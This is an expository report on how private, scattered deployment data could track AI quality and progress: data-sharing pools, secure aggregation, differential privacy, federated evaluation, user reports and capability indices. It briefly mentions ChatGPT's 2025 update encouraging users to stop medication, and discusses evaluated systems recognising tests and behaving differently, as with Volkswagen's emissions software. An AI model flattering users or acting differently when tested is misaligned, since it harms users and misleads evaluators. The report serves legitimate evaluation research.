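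Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to collect the data and, above all, to link it. They would connect information on which products use a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, while complaints might show that some applicants suffer discrimination. Only someone with both could tell whether one model was behind many of the complaints.

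One proposed list of data that governments could request includes the number of users, usage by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how often a product lets the model use tools. Some of this is commercially sensitive, since usage by industry could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. A government could ask companies to share the data voluntarily, as Britain's statistics office does with payment companies, or compel them to answer, as a 2017 British law allows for some business surveys. Asking is quicker and more flexible, but the companies that answer may not be typical. Compelling companies to answer avoids that problem if officials know enough to ask for the right things.

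Measuring AI progress would need much less linking than this. If every company recorded the exact model version and the date, an analyst could match results from different products. A reporting template can't stop a company from choosing easy tasks or submitting results only after a good month, so someone has to check for both.

### The carmakers' pool

The usual way to check private figures is to give them to an intermediary that all the companies trust. Its analysts can look for mistakes before combining the figures.

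US aviation has worked this way since 2007, through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed and combines it with other sources, including the regulator's own, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing*. The trade association NBAA (2019) reported that 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators were taking part by 2019.

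In 2018, MITRE and the US road safety regulator adapted the idea for cars by creating the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). PARTS is the most useful precedent for AI because it has tracked a technology's performance over time. For its largest study, carmakers told MITRE which driver-assistance features 98 million vehicles had when they left the factory. MITRE matched this data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states, according to its *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2025).

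Automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) notes that the analysts knew whether a car had the feature but not whether the driver had left it on. If many drivers switched it off, the feature is more effective than these figures suggest. A later analysis that accounted for how far each car had travelled found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the established method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

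The carmakers gave up little to get these results. The regulator sees only combined figures, and each company privately receives a comparison of its own cars with the rest. The partnership acts only when all its members agree, and the regulator has one vote like every other member. The US Department of Transportation pays the full cost. Thirteen carmakers have now contributed data, including Tesla, and the participants account for about 90% of new US car sales.

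In PARTS, the carmakers supplied lists of equipment but the police recorded the crashes, so no carmaker could improve its results by leaving out crashes. Larkfield's nearest equivalent to a police report is a reopened ticket, and Larkfield keeps those records itself. An intermediary for AI companies would therefore need to spot-check the results, perhaps by choosing 20 of Larkfield's tasks at random and watching its engineers rerun them.

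### When nobody looks at the data

Collecting reports achieves little unless someone searches them for patterns. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told FlightGlobal.

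The FAA had mostly examined these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. An investigator also said staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) listed a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues.

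This mistake would be easy to repeat with AI. If 20 companies each reported a small rise in failures after a provider changed something, and a clerk filed each form as too minor to matter, the pool would detect no more than the companies could separately. Someone has to be responsible for comparing the forms every week.

### What AI companies already share

At least two AI schemes are running, and both deal with security and serious risks, not everyday quality.

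In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the scheme with concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were.

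MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative is closer to what deployers would need. MITRE launched it in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). A company submits an account of an attack on its AI system or an accident involving it. In exchange, it joins the group that receives anonymised data on other companies' incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). The reports follow an existing cybersecurity format described in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024).

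*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the wider project behind the initiative has added more than 20 case studies and 45 attack techniques to MITRE's public catalogue of threats to AI. It doesn't give the number of incidents that companies have shared, but its list of contributors includes JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and HCA Healthcare, which are much more like Larkfield than like OpenAI. Such companies will evidently cooperate on AI when they benefit directly. A bank that hears about an attack on another bank, for example, can protect itself the same day.

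A pool of test results could borrow MITRE's rule that members must give in order to receive. For the first month, only companies that had tested a new model could see the detailed comparison, which would give each company a reason to submit its results.

### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Companies that don't trust any intermediary can still calculate a total together. Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each ran 300 tasks on a new model and counted 12, 30 and 18 failures respectively. They want to know the total number of failures without revealing their own counts.

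Each company splits its count into three random shares. The companies agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so that 1,012 counts as 12. To split its count of 12, Ash picks 417 and 268 at random, then sets the third share to 327, because 417 + 268 + 327 = 1,012. It keeps the first share, sends the second to Birch and sends the third to Cedar. The others do the same. Each company then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result.

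| | Held by Ash | Held by Birch | Held by Cedar | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's shares | 417 | 268 | 327 | 012 |
| Birch's shares | 905 | 640 | 485 | 030 |
| Cedar's shares | 156 | 733 | 129 | 018 |
| Announced | 478 | 641 | 941 | 060 |

The announced numbers add up to 2,060, so the total is 60 failures in 900 tasks, or 6.7%. Birch never sent anyone the number 30. Ash saw one of Birch's shares, 905, but Birch would have been just as likely to send 905 if it had counted three failures or 300.

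Ash can subtract its own 12 from the total and learn that the other two had 48 failures between them, but not how many each had. If only Ash and Birch took part, the total would be 42, and Ash could subtract 12 to get Birch's 30, so a pool needs at least three companies. Three are safe only if no two of them share their counts with each other, since Ash and Cedar together could work out Birch's count in the same way. In a pool of 20, all 19 other members would have to share their counts to work out one company's.

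Totals can also reveal one company's results when the pool's membership changes. If the pool publishes 60 failures for March, then admits a fourth company and reissues the March figure as 85, anyone can work out that the newcomer had 25. The pool should include a newcomer's results only from the next period, though a sudden jump in the total could still hint at the newcomer's count.

A more serious weakness is that Birch could enter 3 instead of 30 and nobody would notice. An intermediary that saw each company's entry might be suspicious of a failure rate of 1%, but in a secure sum nobody else sees the entries. The method therefore suits companies that want an accurate answer for their own use and have little to gain from lying.

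### What minimum sizes and noise cost

A total for a small group can still reveal too much, so a pool needs a minimum group size, like the one in Anthropic's usage tool. In a pool of 20 companies, nine might handle customer support, six write software, three do legal work and two work in medicine. With a minimum of five, the pool couldn't publish separate results for law or medicine, where mistakes may matter most.

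Merging three legal companies and two medical companies into one group of five could hide opposite changes in the two fields. If a new model lowered each legal company's score by 10 points and raised each medical company's score by 15, the average change would be (3 × −10 + 2 × 15) ÷ 5 = 0.

Another option is to add random noise to each published figure. *Differential privacy* is a way of doing this with a guarantee. Its setting, ε (epsilon), limits how much any one record can affect what the public sees. At ε = 0.5, changing one record makes any published result at most 1.65 times as likely as before. With the standard method, the noise stays within about

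3 × *s* ÷ ε

of the true figure 95% of the time, where *s* is the most that one record could change the figure.

Adding random noise to the pooled count protects individual customers with little loss of accuracy. One conversation can change a count of failures by at most 1, so the noise needed to hide it is small, usually within 6. The three companies' total of 60 failures might appear as anything from 54 to 66, and in a pool with thousands of failures the error would hardly matter.

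Protecting a whole company requires far more noise, because its pass rate could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. In a pool of 20, one company could move the average by five points. The pool can reduce the noise by publishing only the average change in pass rate between versions and counting any change larger than 10 points as exactly 10.

| Companies in the pool | Noise in the average pass rate | Noise in the average version change, capped at 10 points |
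|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±30 points | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±1.2 points |
| 600 | ±1 point | ±0.2 points |

Even the capped figure is too noisy to show a five-point fall with 20 companies, but it becomes useful with 100. The cap also hides the size of large drops, since a company whose success rate fell by 40 points would count the same as one that lost 10. A first pool of AI deployers would probably be small, so it would have to protect its members with contracts and minimum group sizes, and use noise only to protect their customers.

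### Sending the test to the data

In the designs described so far, each company writes its own tests. A researcher could instead write one test and send it to every company. Each company would run the test on its own records and return only the scores.

Hospitals can't easily share patients' scans, so medical researchers have tested programs on scans from many hospitals without collecting them in one place. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, they evaluated programs that outline brain tumours, using scans held at 32 institutions around the world. The programs did well on average, but their worst results revealed failures specific to certain data, which a test on scans from two or three hospitals could easily have missed.

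The US standards agency NIST keeps the data in one place instead. It tests face-recognition software from many vendors on images the vendors never see, and often keeps the images secret even afterwards, according to Truong and colleagues. It publishes detailed results, which governments and the biometrics industry use widely.

For companies like Larkfield, the test might be a program that searches old conversations for refunds promised after a payment error. Every company stores its records differently, so an engineer at each one would have to adapt the program, and the researcher couldn't read the conversations to check whether the program had worked. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot had the same difficulty even though they used data from only one company.

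Outside testing can also expose the evaluator's test to the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside testing protect the model owner's privacy but neglect the evaluator's. In their terms, there is a privacy problem when the information the owner wants to keep from the evaluator (*P*ₘ) overlaps with the information the evaluator needs (*R*ₑ). The problem is mutual when the information the evaluator wants to keep secret (*P*ₑ) also overlaps with what the owner needs (*R*ₘ).

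The evaluator may need to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, for example, while the owner wants to keep that vague. The owner also wants to be sure the evaluator is following the rules, but watching it work would reveal the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the official emissions test so well that they could write software that recognised it from details such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars then ran their emission controls properly only during the test.

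When an evaluator sends a test to a deployer such as Larkfield, the questions may also reach the deployer's model provider. Larkfield could add a line to its prompt that happened to fix the tested fault. The provider could keep a copy of the questions, and the evaluator might be unable to verify a promise to store nothing. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, evaluated OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

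Bucknall and colleagues consider three solutions. A neutral intermediary could watch both sides and tell each only what it needs to know, and this seems to be the only practical option for now. A provider might one day be able to use cryptography to prove that it had kept no copy of the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on this. The test could also run in sealed areas inside computer chips, where neither side could look. Researchers had demonstrated this once, but the evaluator could still learn the model's architecture.

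They also address the objection that secrecy makes tests worse. After the evaluator now called METR examined one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped METR find more if it had known METR's method. Larkfield's engineers might likewise have told a researcher to look at payment errors. One compromise would be to write new tasks for every round, keep them secret until the results are in, and then review the tasks with the companies.

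### Reports from users

Even if no company cooperates, outsiders can learn something by asking the people who use AI products. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent systems in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. The organiser combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern emerges.

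Combining reports matters more than collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. The US system for reporting reactions to vaccines, by contrast, combines reports to detect side effects that appear more often than expected. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the combined reports helped establish that the raised risk was in younger men.

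In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Users informally pooled examples by posting them online, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The fault was easy to notice and often funny, so the posts spread. A chatbot that wrongly promised refunds to one customer in 50 would attract much less attention.

A deployer can run such a system itself. Dai and some of her colleagues have studied reports from clinicians in a hospital system that uses an AI tool to write up appointments. If the reports showed that the tool often made mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and tell the tool's maker.

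User reports are much better for discovering faults than for measuring progress. Angry or technically confident people may report more than others, and some people may organize campaigns of false complaints. Reports also usually come without a count of the conversations that went well, and often only the company knows the total number of conversations. Suppose users report 20 faults with an old model and 40 with its successor, so the new model looks twice as bad. If the old model handled 10,000 conversations and the new one 30,000, the rate of reported faults fell from 20 to about 13 per 10,000.

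Donated conversations would help with this, because they include the successes. Nicholas suggests that AI companies let users send their chat histories to researchers, or that researchers collect them through a browser extension. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their conversations. However, donors are unlikely to be typical users, and companies can obstruct the collection. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw, citing an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission then said the agreement did not require the shutdown.

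Nicholas also discusses company transparency reports and direct access to chat logs. Transparency reports can turn into marketing when the company controls the contents. Direct access gives the fullest picture but carries the greatest privacy risk. All three options are designed for popular consumer chatbots, and few people would install a browser extension to help researchers study a customer service chat about a late parcel.

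### What deployers would need

The transport schemes had a neutral analyst, protection for contributors, and a regulator that wanted the scheme to succeed. AI deployers could find a neutral analyst fairly easily, since MITRE already handles confidential data for airlines, carmakers and companies that report AI incidents. The main requirement is that the analyst doesn't sell models or depend on anyone who does.

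Legal protection would be harder to arrange. NBAA describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as founding values of ASIAS. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (August 2025) proposed to protect safety information that companies volunteer through a successor to the ASIAS board from release under freedom of information law, with no time limit. The protection would not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and it would not give companies immunity from punishment.

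A deployer that sent records of its failures to a private pool would be protected only by a contract, and a customer's lawyer might still demand the records in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. But Stein and colleagues warn that complete confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety, and a pool would need a rule for when to disclose a dangerous fault.

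The regulator may be the hardest part to replace. The FAA and the Department of Transportation pay for their schemes, so a small airline or carmaker can join without a large bill. No single regulator covers Larkfield, a law firm and a hospital, and none of them has an obvious reason to pay for the others. A government or charity could provide the money, but the scheme would also need to produce results faster than the carmakers' did. PARTS began in 2018 and published its first study of how well the safety features worked in 2022, and an AI provider might replace its leading model ten times in those four years.

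Carmakers also had an easier task because a rear-end collision means the same thing to Ford and Honda. Customer support companies could agree on what counts as a resolved conversation, but a pool that included different industries to reduce the risk under competition law would have fewer outcomes in common to measure. Collecting the change in each company's pass rate between model versions, instead of the pass rate itself, would ease this problem because many of the differences between companies' definitions would cancel out.

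## Turning scattered private results into a measure of progress

Comparing each company's new results with its own old ones removes many of the differences between companies' tests. An analyst still has to put the changes on a common scale before averaging them. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it is harder to know which results are missing and what changed besides the model.

### A common scale for different tests

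A rise of five percentage points means more at the top of a test than in the middle. A company that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half. *Log-odds* take account of this. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so a pass rate of 75% gives odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

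logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Each company's gain is then

*y* = logit(new pass rate) − logit(old pass rate).

On this scale, going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20, and going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. Here are five invented companies that replaced the same old model with the same new one:

| Company | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
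| A | 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.25 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 80% | 88% | 8 | 0.61 |
| D | 50% | 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| E | 90% | 91% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 3.2 | 0.21 |

A gain of 0.21 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.23. That would raise a company's success rate from 50% to 55%, or from 80% to 83%.

The plain average counts every company equally. A *random-effects model* gives more weight to companies with more precise results, and it allows for the possibility that the new model really does help some companies more than others. It treats each company's gain as the sum of three parts:

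*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is the average gain across companies and *u*ᵢ is the amount by which company *i*'s true gain differs from it. The last part, *e*ᵢ, is chance error from testing a limited number of tasks. If the true differences have variance τ² and the chance error has variance *v*ᵢ, the estimate of the average is

μ = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (*v*ᵢ + τ²).

The analyst estimates τ² by checking how much more the companies' results vary than chance would explain. If each of the five companies ran 2,000 tasks on each version, chance errors would typically be about 0.1 or less, but the gains range from 0 to 0.61. A common estimation method puts τ at about 0.21. The companies' true differences then affect the weights much more than their chance errors do, so the weights are nearly equal and the weighted average is still 0.21.

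The between-company variation, τ, helps estimate what share of companies would do worse with the new model. If true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.21, about one company in six would. The variation might come from differences in the companies' work or in how well the model suits each harness, and the formula can't separate the two.

Variation between companies also limits how precise the average can be. With *N* companies, the standard error cannot fall below τ ÷ √*N*, which is 0.09 for five companies even if each runs a million tasks. With 20 companies the limit is 0.05, so a pool would gain more from recruiting members than from asking existing members for more tasks. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the results from five companies can't show that the new model is better on average.

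### When only the good results appear

If only companies with a gain of at least five points published, readers would see A's 0.25 and C's 0.61, which average 0.43, twice the true figure. A company starting at 50% would then expect to reach 61% instead of 55%. Both published results are accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Selective disclosure can even make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose 100 companies compare a new model with its predecessor, each testing the two models on separate samples of 300 tasks, and both models have a true pass rate of 80% at every company. Six or seven companies would see a gain of five points or more by chance. If only those companies published, readers would see several independent reports of a gain of about six points.

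Medicine has the same problem with unpublished trials, and many journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. A pool could ask Larkfield, the invented support company, to register each test before running it, naming the two model versions, the scoring rule and the reporting date. Larkfield could also submit a digital fingerprint of its task file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a task. This would commit the company to the 300 tasks without revealing them.

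Registration shows how many results are missing but not what they were. The pool would therefore also need a rule that members report the result of every registered test, good or bad. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering scores for their own models, so it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. It can't rerun a private test such as Larkfield's, so a reporting rule matters more for private tests.

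If some members still don't report, the analyst can calculate limits for the true average. Suppose A and C report, and the analyst is confident that each missing gain lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The lowest possible average is (0.25 + 0.61 − 3 × 0.3) ÷ 5, or about −0.01. The highest is 0.35. In general,

width of the range = share of results missing × (highest plausible gain − lowest plausible gain).

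The range is 0.36 wide when three of the five results are missing and 0.12 wide when only one is. It depends on the analyst's assumptions about the missing results, but unlike the figure of 0.43, it shows the gap in the evidence.

Analysts sometimes try to estimate missing results from the published ones. For example, if the published small tests all show large gains, small tests with disappointing results are probably missing. This method needs more results than deployers have published so far.

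### How to fit a capability index

A capability index can combine results even when companies tested different models. In log-odds, the index formula for a model of capability *C* and a test of difficulty *D* and slope α becomes much simpler:

logit(score) = α(*C* − *D*).

When a new model replaces an old one on the same test, the change is therefore α(*C*new − *C*old). The test's difficulty cancels out, so the analyst could compare companies with easy and hard tests. But because the slope α remains, a company with a steeper test would report a larger gain from the same improvement, and some of the variation between companies may come from how they built their tests.

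*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The software started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The paper left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these would do little to link the tests.

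Scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would halving them all and doubling the slopes. The researchers therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

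Larkfield's test could join such an index. Its old model passed 81% of attempts and its new one 86%, a gain of 0.37 in log-odds. If the public index put those models at 150 and 155, Larkfield's test would have a slope of about 0.073 and a difficulty of about 130. Two scores are just enough to calculate these two numbers, so checking the formula requires a third model. The formula predicts that a model at 160 would pass about 90% of attempts. If it passed only 84%, Larkfield would have evidence that the latest gains on public benchmarks had not carried over to customer support.

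But one test is a poor substitute for the whole index. *Rosetta Stone* used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate index scores to time horizons, then tested the relationship on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in those models' time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and a few predicted worse than guessing the average. Larkfield's 300 tasks would probably be no better than these benchmarks as a guide to AI in general.

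### XBOW's test in Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI has already included a private company test in an index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks to judge Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of the benchmarks belonged to XBOW, the automated penetration-testing company that had reported large gains from GPT-5. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

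XBOW builds its test from open-source web applications with known flaws, each frozen at the version that contained the flaw. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, explains that a model passes only if XBOW's system finds a proven way to exploit the flaw within 80 actions. XBOW published the results for six models as odds. To fit them into its index, Epoch AI converted them back to pass rates:

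*p* = odds ÷ (1 + odds).

Odds of 4, for example, become 80%. Epoch AI read the values from a published chart and could not confirm further details with XBOW. The odds also depend on how much text a model may produce, and Epoch AI's notes don't give the limit at which it took its readings or the number of tasks. XBOW left Claude Opus 4.7 out of one of its charts because that model interacts with XBOW's system in an unusual way, so the selection of models partly reflects its harness.

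A percentage drop in misses is enough to calculate a minimum gain, even without the starting pass rate. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, which means a gain of at least 0.54 in log-odds (−ln 0.58). That is larger than the gains of four of the five invented companies. When both models could read the application's source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws, a gain of at least 0.80.

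XBOW's test probably had little influence on the seven-month estimate, because Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four other sets of tests. The case shows that an index can include private results even if the people who build it can't see the tasks. A one-page form listing the number of tasks, the harness and the text limit would have made XBOW's figures much more useful.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current method, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to those in the general index. Epoch first fits all the benchmarks together to estimate each benchmark's slope and difficulty. Keeping those values fixed, it recalculates each model's capability from its cybersecurity scores alone. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats this many times with random selections of each model's results.

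A customer support index could work the same way. It could show that one model was unusually good at support, or that performance on support had suddenly jumped ahead. But because Epoch AI scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, the support index could not show that AI was improving more slowly at support than at mathematics over several years.

Anthropic runs a version of the index on its own internal benchmarks. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, that model scores 162.1 points and Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with confidence intervals several points wide, so the two are effectively tied. The intervals may be too narrow, because Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as the usual methods would.

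### Harness improvements

Companies often improve the harness at the same time as they change the model. Someone who compares only the start and end results will credit the model with both. To separate the two, a company can run each model in each harness, as in this invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 78% |
| New model | 74% | 84% |

Going from 70% to 84% is a gain of 0.81 in log-odds. The new model accounts for 0.20 of that gain when tested in the old harness and 0.39 when tested in the new one. The second figure may be larger because engineers wrote the new prompts with that model in mind. Neither figure is the single correct answer, so the pool should collect both. If a company can run only one extra test, running the new model in the old harness is enough to isolate the effect of a version change.

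The harness gain is still real for customers, so it belongs in a forecast of AI's effects on employment but not in a forecast of how good the next model will be.

### Shifting tasks

People give better models harder work, and companies replace old test tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of its staff's sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. That is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, about ten times the average in the example of five companies. But Claude judged the sessions, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rates in the short term. The figure understates the improvement if staff moved on to harder problems over those months, and overstates it if they learned which problems to avoid.

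A fixed task removes this uncertainty. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

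Both groups had an AI model, so this trial should avoid the problem that spoiled METR's earlier one, in which people refused to work without AI. The main weakness is that a single task might suit Fable 5. Larkfield and the other pool members could supply the variety of tasks that METR's design lacks.

When a company replaces its tasks, a model that ran on both the old and new sets can link them, as with the editions of CursorBench. Suppose the second of three models ran on both sets. If it gained 0.30 over the first model on the old tasks, and the third gained 0.25 over it on the new tasks, the total gain is 0.55. Adding the gains works properly only if the two sets have similar slopes.

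### Saturated tests

Log-odds are unstable near 100%, so a test with scores in that range can hide a large improvement or exaggerate a tiny one. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually add half a success and half a failure to the counts. With that adjustment, passing all 300 of Larkfield's tasks instead of 299 would raise the log-odds by 1.1, five times the average gain in the example. A company at that level should report its failure counts and write harder tasks.

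Sometimes the maximum score is below 100% because some tasks are impossible. ExploitGym, one of the tests in the cyber index, tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could produce the required kind of attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeds on 52% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 80%, which raises its log-odds from 0.08 to 1.39.

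Tests with no maximum score can also stop being useful for comparing models. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. On the standard version, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same, with average speed-ups of about 70 and 69 times. On a harder version that starts from code someone has already optimised, Mythos 5 managed about eight times and Opus 5 about 14 times.

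### From eight times the code to faster research

Forecasters can also use private figures to predict how fast AI will improve. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster this made Anthropic's researchers. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree.

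Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. A researcher's output *Y* depends on the amount of code *q*ₙ and the amount of other work *q*ₒ, such as thinking and writing:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1 − β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at 50%. If code output grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, research output grows by

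*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

On this estimate, AI is as useful as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast.

The formula assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. If code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers will shift time away from coding as it gets faster. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will code more. A more general formula includes this through σ, which measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding, then

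*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1).

When σ is 2, for instance, *U* is (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* is *g*²/*U*. If *M* is 8, *g* is about 4.8 and *U* is about 2.9.

| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

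The answer barely changes because the eightfold rise in code already reflects how researchers reallocated their time. If coding is 23 times as fast but code output has risen only eightfold, researchers must now spend much less time coding. The answer is stable partly by coincidence, since the effect of σ nearly cancels out when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa keeps β at 50% throughout but acknowledges that he is very unsure of it. The first formula gives 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its staff divided their time before and after they began using coding agents.

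AI may also speed up routine code more than difficult code. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The strongest objections concern the code itself. AI models may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval, ten people). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4, which lowers the researcher speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still grew to eight times the old level in mid-2026.

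Some of the extra code may be of little use, like the tools METR's own staff would otherwise have skipped. Researchers may write more code because it has become more fun, but the formula assumes they divide their time in the way that most helps research. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks wordy code and low-value code together could reduce the real increase to about 2.5 times. The first formula would then give a speed-up of only 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from one number.

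Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* similarly argues that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up, though it accepts that the number of AI-written lines a company merges has some predictive value. Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times, from coding agents alone. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 survey of 130 research staff was higher, about four times. Such opinions should be adjusted downward, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

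Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows with labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A researcher speed-up of 2.83 would then make progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), and doubling the pace of progress would take a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

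### What a forecaster should change

Public benchmarks give forecasters a starting point. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Five points on the index correspond to one doubling of time horizons, so time horizons are doubling roughly every four months. Extending that trend assumes the pace will stay the same, and evidence from inside the AI companies can help forecasters judge whether it will.

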